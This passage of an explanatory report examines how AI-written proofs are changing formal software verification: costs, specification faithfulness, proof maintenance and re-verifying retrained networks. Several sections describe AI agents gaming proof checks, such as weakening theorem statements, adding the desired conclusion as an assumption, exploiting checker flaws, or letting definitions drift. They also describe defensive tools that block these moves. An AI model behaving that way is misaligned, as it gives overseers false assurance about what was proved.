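Most of this evidence is also getting old. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the leading AI models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. Brugger and colleagues finished their study at about that time. Eight of their interviewees looked forward to AI that would generate specifications and proofs, and one thought it could considerably change the balance of costs and benefits. The other interviewees' comments about expertise and proof effort describe work that people still did largely by hand.

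For *ZKP Security Tools and Verification*, a survey from July 2026, Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues contacted 200 practitioners in the zero-knowledge proof industry and received answers from 36 developers and 12 security auditors. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It is a cryptographic message, not a proof about software, but the software that produces and checks it has to be correct because an error can let an attacker forge money on a blockchain.

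Most of the developers (85 percent) and auditors (83 percent) already used language models routinely, but most still relied on people to review code by hand. Security tools took a lot of effort to start using, according to 57 percent of the developers and 45 percent of the auditors, though this question covered simpler ways of finding bugs as well as formal verification. Kolozyan and colleagues identify two other main barriers: tools support too few programming languages, and specifications take effort to write. Both groups requested automated formal verification more than any other missing tool.

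This industry is a useful test because its software handles billions of dollars, so a low cost of failure can hardly explain why people don't verify more of it. The practitioners want proof and have AI to help them, yet they still report trouble with integration and specifications. However, twelve auditors are a very small group, and Kolozyan and colleagues mostly approached people at well-known projects through personal contacts. The respondents rated language models as weak at finding the most specialised kinds of bug, but over 80 percent expected AI to outperform most human security researchers within three years.

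More than 80 percent of practitioners in both groups were at least somewhat concerned about the trusted base of formal verification tools, which proofs assume to be correct. Kolozyan and colleagues think language models may reduce the work of writing, translating and maintaining specifications, but cannot establish whether a specification captures what its designers intended. They recommend that the people who define that intent and the people who assess security jointly own each specification and review it independently.

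## Whether machine-written proofs have removed the cost and expertise barriers

By mid-November 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each used AI to prove properties of widely used software, with far more lines of proof than any team has written by hand. Their projects are an early test of Kleppmann's forecast that AI will make formal verification mainstream.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

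Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a company that works on verified software. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points, small programs that pass input to a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

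Nobody had to invent this specification. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing open-source software. Fuzzing means running a program on a great many generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it fail, so developers had already written the entry points as tests. Running such a test on one input x shows only that

run(x) ends normally.

Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into the claim that

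for every input x under 64 MB, run(x) ends normally.

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can't try them all. Suppose a library reads files with nested brackets and calls itself once for each opening bracket. A file with a million opening brackets might use up the memory set aside for those calls. A fuzzer may never generate that file, but nobody can complete the proof unless the program handles it.

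Claude's proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to a Russian-language news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. The seL4 proof has 23 lines per line of C, and a line of C usually compiles to several instructions, so Claude's proofs are much longer for a program of the same size. Their length would be a serious drawback if people had to read them, but Rocq checks them automatically.

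Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude could not prove some of the targets. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those, along with the proofs for targets that needed no changes to their code.

The proofs concern compiled programs, so they don't assume that the compiler is correct, but they do rely on a model of the computer in which a program runs as a single thread under Linux on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. OpenNET notes that the model leaves out problems caused by multiple threads, by code that a program loads as it runs, and by faulty hardware. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, not RISC-V, so few people run the exact programs that Claude verified. In separate work, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary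 Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what may be the first machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running under Linux. Leip considers x86 notably harder to model than RISC-V.

The no-crash property is also weak, because a library that ignored its input and stopped immediately would satisfy it. Nor does it exclude logic bugs, in which a program runs without crashing but breaks a rule its developers took for granted, for example by showing one customer another customer's invoice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) observes that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

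In more ambitious parts of the project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for a subset of the Python programming language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves. Since that description could be wrong, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the usual one. The results matched for 99.95 percent of the programs and differed for about 850. OpenNET reports that the mismatches were known edge cases.

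### Security proofs for Signal

Google DeepMind chose properties that are much harder to state. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, report proofs about libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in the app Signal. The protocol begins with a handshake, in which two devices agree on a secret key, and then keeps changing the keys as messages pass between them. The proofs establish that

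- the key from the handshake stays secret,
- each party is really talking to the other,
- an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages,
- a conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

AlphaProof Code is a team of AI agents. One agent writes the specification in Lean under human guidance, and other agents then search for proofs by themselves. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's core checker confirms it against the approved specification, so the agents cannot succeed by weakening what they have to prove.

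The work by Chaudhuri and colleagues contains about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the processor's instructions. Nobody needs to read the 6.5 million lines, which are about 250 times as long as the part people have to trust. Five people did the work in four weeks. Chaudhuri and colleagues say these are the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

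The proofs concern a compiled test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). They also rest on assumptions about cryptography. Some are symbolic proofs, which generally assume that encrypted data can be read only with the right key. Others are computational proofs, which usually assume that the attacker has limited computing power and that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. If someone found a fast way to solve one of those problems, the proof would still be valid, but messages might not stay secret.

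### A formal copy of Python

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) deals with software that has no precise definition. CPython is the program that runs almost all Python code. Python has a reference manual, but it gives little detail on unusual cases, so in practice CPython's behavior defines the language.

The model Opus 5.5 processed one function at a time. An agent first translated the function into Lean line by line, including its quirks, then compared the translation with the original running in Python on at least 50,000 tricky inputs. If the two agreed, the agent stated a property that should always be true of the function and proved it either true or false. A second agent, which had done none of this work, then tried to find errors in the result.

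One of the functions works out how many numbers are in a range. Counting up from lo in steps of a given size and stopping before hi gives

1 + ⌊(hi − 1 − lo) / step⌋

numbers, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. From 0 to 10 in steps of 3, the formula gives 1 + ⌊9/3⌋ = 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. CPython computes this with numbers that wrap around to zero past a maximum, and it switches to a slower method for very large ranges. The agent proved that the fast method, the slow method and the code that chooses between them always give the correct count.

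By November the agents had written 613,318 lines of Lean, and 4,071 functions, about 16 percent of CPython, had passed the final check. The work also produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

### How much labour and money the machines save

The teams behind the landmark hand-written proofs produced 10,000 to 12,000 lines of proof per person-year. Five people working for four weeks is about 0.4 person-years. The labour behind the no-crash proofs is harder to count. Anthropic said the work took a few weeks, and its article names 15 authors. If all of them had worked on it full-time for six weeks, the total would be 1.8 person-years.

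| Project | Lines of proof | Person-years | Lines of proof per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 200,000 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Signal | 6.5 million | 0.4 | 16 million |
| No-crash proofs | 180 million | 1.8 | 100 million |

The last column exaggerates the gain, because proofs about machine instructions are long and machine-written ones may be longer than necessary. Total labour is a better measure. At $200,000 a person-year, the Signal team's time cost about $80,000, compared with $4 million for seL4. This comparison still slightly overstates the machines' advantage, since 9 of seL4's 20 person-years went into general tools and libraries, and the newer teams could build on decades of work on Lean, Rocq and formal descriptions of processors. But the Signal proofs took less than a twentieth of even the remaining 11 person-years.

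Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, describes in *finding bugs that frontier models miss* a Rocq proof that took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. The company expects that agents could now do more than 95 percent of it, leaving about one day of human work. Because the company already knows the proof, this forecast probably understates the work a new one would take.

*claude vs student rocq proof* describes a failed attempt in which the user ran Claude on a single hard proof for four days in April. After more than 3,000 rounds of writing and checking, at a cost of about $3,000, five lemmas were still unproved. Claude kept producing text that was nearly right but never passed the checker. Three thousand dollars is less than a week of an expert's salary, so failures have become cheap by the standards of this field. But a client still can't be sure in advance that a given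 budget will be enough to finish a proof, and this uncertainty was one of the reasons Galois found proofs hard to sell.

Machine-written proofs require spending on computing as well as labour, because the search for proofs uses a lot of computing. Anthropic and Google run their own models, so their costs are a poor guide to what a customer would pay. What a customer could afford is easier to estimate. Suppose a firm has a library of 10,000 lines, and a proof would remove one bug per 1,000 lines, each worth $5,000 to remove. The proof is then worth $5 a line, so the firm could spend up to $50,000 on it. An expert costs about $4,000 a week, so six weeks of specification and review would leave $26,000 for computing.

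A no-crash proof based on existing tests could well fit this budget, though it would be worth less than $5 a line because it prevents only some bugs. A proof like the one for Signal would not fit, since 20 person-weeks of work cost $80,000 before computing costs. Machine-written proofs have therefore weakened the cost barrier most for properties that need almost no new specification. For richer properties, proofs are now cheap enough to be attractive for many additional critical components, but probably not yet for a typical product.

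### What a valid proof can miss

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an essay from the company Runtime Verification, points out that this doesn't establish whether the formal model matches the program or whether the specification matches what people want. When a language model writes the formal model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two, errors in either can go unnoticed.

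A specification can be empty, meaning that its assumptions never hold and any conclusion can be proved from them. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from *FaithformBench*, a 2026 benchmark that includes deliberately wrong steps of reasoning. One step goes from 3ˣ = 5 to 3ˣ⁺² = 51, although the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. An AI system that translates mathematics into Lean turned this step into a theorem about every natural number x (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, because 3¹ is 3 and 3² is already 9, so the false step became provable. Similarly, a proof that a payment system never loses money is worthless if it assumes something about payments that is never true.

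More often, the property is true but too weak. Andrews and Zhang first asked their agents to prove at least one thing about every function. The agents did so correctly, but a review found that fewer than half of the functions it checked had adequate theorems, and only 21 percent did in one file. A typical theorem stated that if the range function returns a number, the number is at least zero. A function that always crashes satisfies this, and so does one that is off by one when counting down.

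A theorem can also be proved about a copy of a program that behaves differently from the original. In the Lean copy of Python's fast JSON encoder, which turns data into text, requests for memory always succeed, so a proof that relied on this was valid for the copy but wrong about real Python. Tolmach and Klaus describe a similar error in an AI-written formal model of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers. The servers elect a leader by voting, and the real code overwrites a server's old vote when a new one arrives. The model put all votes into a set, so outdated votes stayed there.

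Errors can also occur in software that the proof does not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The proof covered the program but assumed that the runtime was correct.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in verified distributed systems, mostly caused by false assumptions of this kind. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. These assumptions concerned only a small part of the trusted base, mostly where verified code met unverified code, so testers know where to look. The researchers built a toolkit that focused on those places, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

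A customer who reads only the word "verified" cannot tell which parts of the code the proofs leave out. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* continued a public dispute over five vulnerabilities the firm had reported in Cryspen's cryptographic libraries. The two companies disagree sharply about how Cryspen handled the reports. Cryspen's reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, argues that proof eliminates whole classes of bugs from large parts of a codebase and lets testers concentrate on the rest. Cryspen also began rewriting its documentation to state the limits more clearly, which suggests that the earlier version was not clear enough.

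An error is least likely in the proof checker, but would do the most damage there. If a checker accepts a contradiction such as 0 = 1, every statement follows from it. A person writing a proof by hand would be unlikely to stumble on such a flaw, but an AI that makes millions of attempts, and succeeds whenever the checker accepts one, might find it without anyone intending it to. Keles reports that people now discuss this possibility when a new Lean proof appears, and that a separate tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate Lean proofs.

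Keles considers the trusted base huge even for proofs about compiled programs, because it includes formal descriptions of both the processor and Linux. He adds that proof is more vulnerable than testing to errors in these descriptions. A proof covers every run of a program rather than the single run covered by a test, so one mistake in a definition can undermine the whole proof.

### How well models write specifications

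People could also leave specification to AI if models were good at it, but several 2026 measurements that Tolmach and Klaus collected suggest that models are much better at writing formal text than at making it match the system it describes. On SysMoBench, which asks models to describe real systems in TLA+, specifications by leading models scored near 100 percent for syntax but only about 46 percent for conformance to the actual code. When the researchers asked Claude to specify Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol, its answer passed every check but was essentially the specification printed in the original Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd.

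The gap is smaller in mathematics, where one agent got 89.5 percent of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean, and 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. *FaithformBench* found that every specially trained translator it tested sometimes turned a false statement into a true one, as in the example with 3ˣ = 5. The translators that handled correct statements best did this most. This is a problem for verification because a proof attempt should expose false statements about a program.

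In Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, model-written specifications left out assumptions about inputs, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. When other language models judged those specifications, they missed a quarter of the failures. If a model writes 100 specifications, 60 of them faithful, and an AI judge catches three-quarters of the other 40 without rejecting any good ones, the judge passes 70 specifications, of which 10, or one in seven, are wrong. The two rates come from different tasks, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a second model's approval is not enough to show that a specification is faithful.

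Models improve quickly, and the best models of December 2026 may already beat these scores. None of the figures compares models with human experts, who also write bad specifications. The difference in feedback between proofs and specifications will probably last. A checker rejects a bad proof at once, but nothing rejects a bad specification, which may even make the proof easier. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove.

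Developers can supply some of the missing feedback. After their first attempt, Andrews and Zhang told the reviewing agent to check whether a broken version of the function could satisfy each theorem. They also ran each accepted statement against real Python. In the file that implements Python's types, reviewers accepted none of the 142 functions at the first review and 135 by the fifth. In another file, of 39 functions, the number accepted fell from 35 to 29 between the third and seventh reviews, because reviewers discovered that some accepted theorems were wrong about real Python. It reached 37 at the ninth. Repeated review helps, but a file that has passed its latest review may still contain errors that the next one would find.

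All of these checks need something to compare the specification with. An agent can run CPython because it already exists. Other projects in which machines produced specifications with little human help also had something to compare against. The no-crash proofs started from existing tests, and the zlib proof started from a published standard. Alcides Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the company Harmonic used its AI agent to prove that a faster version of a C library for arithmetic was equivalent to the original, which served as the specification.

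Theorem's *lf-lean* concludes from a project of this kind that verified software can scale without extra human oversight for each new piece. Its tool generated correctness specifications for 1,276 translations between proof languages, and nobody had to define what "correct" meant in each case. Theorem estimates that the verification alone would have taken people 2.5 person-years. The conclusion about scaling holds for translation, where the result only has to mean the same as the source. It doesn't follow for a new product, which has no earlier version to match. Even where an earlier version exists, a proof of equivalence carries over its mistakes, and equivalence is the wrong goal if the new version should behave differently, as when a hospital wants a better booking system.

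### The expertise that firms still need

The scarcest skill used to be writing proofs, and much of that skill was knowing how to get a proof tool to accept them. Machines now do most of this work. In Galois' earlier essay *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert found that Claude could complete many complex steps but still needed a "project manager" to guide it. In AlphaProof Code, the agents search for proofs without that guidance once people have approved the specification.

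Of the uses of formal methods, finding bugs now requires the least expertise. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had an AI model formalise part of the company's software in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Mistakes in the formal model do little harm here, because a developer can run the real program to see whether a reported bug exists. Running the program can't confirm that no bugs remain, so to check that claim the developer has to understand the specification and the formal model behind it.

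Someone also has to make choices that no prover can make. Tolmach and Klaus list questions about a queue that several parts of a program share, including whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether memory can run out, and which operations can be interrupted. An engineer who doesn't know to ask these questions will not notice a model's bad answers to them.

Specialists led the autumn projects. Nickolai Zeldovich, who has worked for years on verified file systems, and Jason Gross, who helped develop verified cryptographic code, worked on Anthropic's. Leip describes the x86 project as a combination of leading AI models and expert human guidance. A few specialists can now do far more than before, which eases the shortage, but these projects don't show that a firm without specialists could have done the same. Once specialists have described a processor or built a tool that turns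 tests into theorems, other firms can reuse their work. Proving the no-crash property may then take little more expertise than fuzzing does today.

Review takes time even for people who have the skill. If an expert reads 100 lines of formal specification an hour, reading the 26,000 trusted lines that the Signal proofs rely on would take 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. The whole project took 20 person-weeks, so careful readings by two outside experts would add about 65 percent to the human effort. The next project can reuse some of those lines, which describe the processor, but each new program needs its own security properties.

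*libshrincs* (2026) is a library for a signature scheme that researchers have proposed for Bitcoin. Language models produced most of its proofs, which cover both the scheme's security and the C code. The library comes with a tutorial to help reviewers who don't know Rocq check whether the definitions capture the intended scheme and whether the theorem gives a useful guarantee. This addresses one of the oldest complaints about formal methods, that the people who understand what a system is for cannot read its specification. Cryptographers are unusually well prepared to read one because they already state security as mathematics, whereas a doctor or a railway signaller would need much more than a tutorial on notation.

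Other researchers used to do some of the reviewing. Keles recalls that they examined seL4 and CompCert and built further systems on them, and that both still had bugs. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. The number of people who can judge a specification has not grown that fast, so most new proofs will reach users with less outside scrutiny than the old ones had. Even if a developer states exactly what it has proved, a firm buying the software will still need someone who can tell whether those properties are the right ones.

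## Whether proofs can keep up with changing code and retrained models

A proof covers one version of a program, but most firms keep changing their programs, which is why several of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees wanted to verify only "frozen" code. Machines now write proofs far more cheaply than people do, but a firm has to keep paying for them if each new release invalidates the old ones.

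### Why small edits break proofs

A written proof depends on details that have little to do with why the theorem is true. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, gives an example from Coq. A proof often begins by naming the theorem's assumptions, and if the author doesn't choose names, Coq generates them, such as H, H0 and H1. If someone later adds an assumption at the front, the old H becomes H0, and Coq rejects the proof because every step that mentions H now refers to the wrong assumption, even though the argument is still sound.

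Tidying the code can have the same effect. Programmers often move a few lines of a function into a separate helper function, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. A proof that relies on Lean replacing the function's name with its definition then fails, because the definition now contains the helper's name instead of those lines. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tried to repair 139 such failures mechanically by adding the helper's name to the definitions that Lean expands. This fixed 109 of them, usually by changing two tokens on one line. It worked for 51 of 54 reference proofs but only 58 of 85 proofs by AI provers.

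Proofs that rely on an SMT solver avoid much of this detail, but they can fail after an edit that seems irrelevant. Brute force would take too long, so the solver uses rules of thumb to decide what to try first. Reordering a formula or adding a fact can make its search much longer. Suppose four trivially different versions of a query take 2, 2, 2 and 30 seconds. With a ten-second limit, the last one fails even though the claim is true.

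*Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026) measures this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the running times divided by their mean. The coefficient is 0 for a perfectly stable solver and 12.1 / 9 ≈ 1.3 in the example. The study covered 60,000 forms of queries from three software domains and found that instability is still significant. Researchers have reduced it somewhat. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) describes earlier work that traced part of the problem to irrelevant facts in the query and filtered them out.

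### What maintenance cost the seL4 team

Published figures on proof maintenance are scarce. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) notes that relatively little work exists even on how to maintain large libraries of formal proofs. The seL4 developers could not give a general formula for the effort involved, but they recorded what several changes to the kernel required.

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Work to repair the proof |
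|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day to write | 2–3 days |
| New call that combines existing calls | 1 day to design and write | less than a quarter of a person-month |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months to design and write | 1.5–2 person-years |

The reply permissions took so much work because the kernel creates and deletes them while it passes messages. This broke invariants about permissions in general, and the team had to revise them and prove them again for the whole kernel. Five percent of 8,700 lines is 435 lines, so at $200,000 a person-year the change cost at least $460 a line, about the same as the original proof. The existing proof saved the team nothing on that change, whereas local optimisations took little effort to re-verify.

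The seL4 team has kept its proofs up to date since 2009. A message on the seL4 developers' mailing list calls predicting the cost of re-proof "a bit of a black art" and says that anyone who wants a new verified feature outside the team's plans must bring enough funding. It adds that verified code avoids the usual stream of fixes for implementation bugs.

The team puts off some improvements because changed code needs new proofs. In 2014 the verified routine for passing a message took 227 processor cycles, while the best unverified version took 188. The developers saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but the routine depends on the processor, and each further gain in speed was less likely to justify another round of proof.

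### Proof alongside frequent releases

Black, Boca and Bowen (2009) see no practical conflict between formal methods and agile development. They suggest that programmers write logical statements into the code and have a tool check them after every change. In large examples, the tools for SPARK, a language designed for verification, typically proved 97 percent of such statements automatically. They also recommend quick checks of designs with the modelling tool Alloy. In their example, adding a name to an address book and then deleting it should leave the book unchanged. Alloy finds that this fails when the name was already there, because the deletion removes the original entry.

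They admit that formal methods cannot stop customers from changing the requirements, and that agile teams will not wait for slow tools. They also reject the idea that either approach greatly reduces total effort. They support their case mostly with argument and small examples, and end by calling for a realistic trial.

Amazon's encryption library s2n implements TLS, the protocol that protects much of the traffic on the web, and its developers change it continually. Since November 2016, Amazon has rerun proofs about parts of s2n whenever someone submits a change, and the system reports a failed proof just as it reports a failed test. When the team published its results in 2018, the proofs had run 956 times, and engineers had needed to update them only three times. Each update was ready before the code review ended. Some of the 956 changes didn't touch verified code, so these numbers make maintenance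 look a little easier than it was.

The team achieved this by separating what changes often from what rarely changes. One verified part computes HMAC, a code that lets the receiver of a message detect tampering. The official definition of HMAC had changed only once since 2002, so a hand-written Coq proof that the definition is secure rarely needs updating. A second specification describes the calculation piece by piece, as the C program performs it. A tool translates the C code into formulas, and an SMT solver checks that they match this second specification. If a programmer rewrites the inside of a function, the tool repeats the comparison. People usually have to edit the proof only when a function's inputs or its stored data change.

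To get this automation, the team accepted a result that it describes as short of full proof. The tool checks a sample of key and message sizes, chosen to cover every branch of the code, and assumes that the underlying hash functions are correct. Verification also took about three months for HMAC and eight for the handshake that opens a TLS connection.

Amazon's experience with a larger cryptographic library, AWS-LC, was similar. According to Amazon Web Services' *Formal Verification of AWS LibCrypto* (2024), developers cannot submit a change until all the proofs pass, and running them takes about 30 minutes. In 2023 there were 616 proposed changes and around 16 proof fixes, or about one fix for every 38 changes. Tautschnig and Tuttle, who spent four years applying model checking to Amazon's C code, report that the effort is reasonable and predictable, and that developers increasingly write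 their own specifications. The seL4 team found the effort much harder to predict, but it was proving the behaviour of a whole kernel, in which one change can affect everything else.

Facebook applied automated reasoning to far more code. *Continuous Reasoning* (O'Hearn, 2018) describes formal reasoning that keeps pace with developers' frequent changes to a codebase. Facebook's tool Infer analyses each function separately and summarises the memory state the function needs before it runs and the state it leaves afterwards. After an edit, Infer can reuse the summaries of code that the edit didn't affect.

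The timing of Infer's reports strongly affected whether programmers acted on them. According to O'Hearn's talk *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, programmers fixed about 0 percent of the problems Infer reported in a batch after they had finished their changes, but about 70 percent when the same analysis reported problems during code review. By the time of the talk, programmers had fixed over 100,000 bugs that Infer caught before release.

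However, the properties Infer checks are much weaker than those proved for seL4 or even s2n. Infer looks for general kinds of error, such as using a pointer that points to nothing, so nobody has to specify what an app should do. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, by Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, describes the aim as preventing the bugs that engineers and data from live use show to matter most to the company's products. A clean report therefore doesn't prove that the code is free of bugs. Facebook's experience shows that formal reasoning can keep pace with hundreds of millions of lines of code, but it is weak evidence that complete proofs could.

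### AI that repairs proofs

AI should reduce the work of maintaining a proof, just as it reduces the work of writing the first one, because a checker can reject every bad repair. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes ACDC, a system that tests a verified compiler and hands the failures to a coding agent. When the agent's fix changes code that a proof covers, the agent also updates the proof. The researchers know of no earlier system in which automatic code repairs also triggered proof updates.

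Local repairs also seem to be cheaper than starting again. *BlueprintRepair* (Khrulev, 2026) tested AI models on 142 deliberately broken proof plans, each a network of lemmas leading to a theorem. The models could change the plan through small, predefined operations, patch the text, or rewrite the whole file. With one model, all three methods solved almost the same number of localised failures, but patching cost 1.3 times as much per solved case as the predefined operations, and rewriting cost 2.06 times as much. Real changes to software may break proofs in messier ways. But an agent can always discard a broken proof and search for a new one, so a later repair should rarely cost much more than the first proof.

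The bigger danger, for repairs as for original proofs, is that the agent succeeds by changing what it has to prove, for example by adding the desired conclusion as an assumption. To prevent this, *CAPRI* (2026) marks which text a model may edit and rejects any repair that changes anything else.

The same problem can build up over many edits that each look harmless. In *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026), a researcher started with nine files of definitions and theorem statements about a system of two water tanks and used ChatGPT to look for the missing proofs. Isabelle accepted the finished theory, but some of its definitions and assumptions no longer matched the original task. The paper calls this "theory drift".

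*ProofPatch* (2026) lets reviewers pin a statement they have approved, and blocks any edit that changes it or the definitions it depends on. In 344 runs of an AI agent, no change to a pinned statement got through. The tool also keeps earlier reviews valid when a change doesn't affect the meaning of the reviewed statements. Across 229 pairs of consecutive versions of Lean's mathematics library, it sent 118 of 12,898 simulated review decisions (0.9 percent) back to a person.

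Maintaining a proof is becoming a matter of computing time when the specification stays the same, but if customers want different behaviour, someone has to change the specification and approve the change. The requirements of a booking system change much more often than mathematical definitions, so a firm building such a system should expect to repeat far more than 0.9 percent of its reviews.

### Reusing a proof after the weights change

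Developers update learned components too, by retraining them or fine-tuning them (training them further on new examples). Either can change all of the network's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so a proof about the old weights doesn't automatically hold for the new ones. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which fine-tuning rapidly eroded the safeguards of large models even when users meant no harm.

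*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) contrasts neural networks with ordinary programs, in which a change often affects only a small part of the code and a verifier can keep its results for the rest. An update to a network usually alters weights in one or more whole layers, so there may be no unchanged part for which the verifier can reuse its results.

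Their tool, IVAN, reuses the way the verifier divided up the problem. It works on networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. If the verifier can't settle a property directly, it picks one unit and considers two cases, one for each sign of the unit's input. It keeps splitting until it can settle every case. A network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, so the choice of which units to split matters a great deal.

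IVAN records the splits that worked for the old network and starts from them on the new one. In a small example, a verifier starting from scratch performs nine calculations, four on problems it then has to split and five on the final cases. Starting from the old splits skips the four calculations on problems that need splitting. IVAN also drops splits that helped little, which reduces the total to three. It repeats the calculation for each remaining case with the new weights, so the result is as reliable as a fresh proof.

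Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN mainly on networks whose weights they had rounded to save memory and time, a change called quantization. For image classifiers, they verified local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given image do not change the answer. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch for these classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The speed-up was larger when the rounding was finer. On one classifier, it was 4.4 times with 16-bit weights and 2 times with 8-bit weights.

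The researchers randomly changed every weight in five image classifiers and compared IVAN with verifying from scratch. IVAN's advantage disappeared when the changes were larger.

| Random change to each weight | Speed-up across the five networks | Networks on which IVAN was slower |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 to 2.0 times | 0 |
| 5% | 0.6 to 1.6 times | 1 |
| 10% | 0.6 to 1.05 times | 4 |

Ugare and colleagues say that even the 2 percent change alters a network more than quantization or fine-tuning does in practice, so IVAN may well be able to handle light fine-tuning. Retraining from a new random start could produce entirely different weights, which would make the old splits of little use.

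For changes to the last layer alone, they prove how much a network can change before the old splits might stop working. For a property about a single output, the old splits still suffice if

size of the change ≤ m / s,

where m is the margin by which the old proof succeeded, s is the largest possible size of the signals entering the layer, and the size of the change is the square root of the sum of its squares. If m is 2 and s is 50, the limit is 0.04. A property that held only narrowly tolerates almost no change.

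Other studies found similar limits. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that a verifier can probably reuse many results after a small modification, but a large one may even require extra search. *MUC-G4* (2025) found that old proofs carried over well to quantized networks and less well to pruned ones, from which developers have removed connections. Reuse doesn't always save time, even when the weights stay fixed and only the question changes. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that an existing method made verification up to 1.91 times as fast on some networks and 1 to 14 percent slower on others.

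Network verifiers find their proofs automatically, so nobody has to repair a broken proof by hand. A developer can rerun the verifier after each update, much as Amazon reruns its proofs about s2n. Speed-ups of two to four times shorten these reruns for networks that a verifier can already handle, but they hardly help with networks thousands of times too large.

### Proving in advance that an update is safe

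A developer can also prove a property before the update. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) replaces each weight with an interval, such as 0.48 to 0.52, and verifies all the networks whose weights lie in those intervals together. An update that keeps every weight inside its interval needs no new proof. Wider intervals allow larger updates but make the calculation less precise, until the verifier can no longer prove the property.

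Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest such region of weights. Let φ(θ, x, y) measure how badly a network with weights θ does on an input x with correct answer y. They seek a region T around the current weights such that

for every θ in T, the average of φ(θ, x, y) ≤ δ.

If fine-tuning would take the weights outside T, the method moves them back to the nearest point inside, whatever data or training method produced the update. In tests on image recognition, hate speech detection and adaptation to new languages, the method matched or beat existing ways of preventing a network from forgetting earlier tasks.

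The guarantee concerns an average. In the experiments φ was one minus the accuracy, so δ = 0.05 means the network still answers at least 95 percent of old-task cases correctly, but it could start to fail on any particular case, including a dangerous one. The developers also have to estimate the average from a finite sample, which leaves some probability that the guarantee is wrong. The best weights for the new task may also lie outside T.

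### Saying what should stay the same

A programmer who tidies up a function can state exactly what the change should preserve. For every input x,

new(x) = old(x).

If the change adds a feature, the programmer can often specify which inputs it affects and require the old behaviour on all the others. A developer who quantizes a network also wants its answers to stay the same, and proof reuse has worked best for this kind of update.

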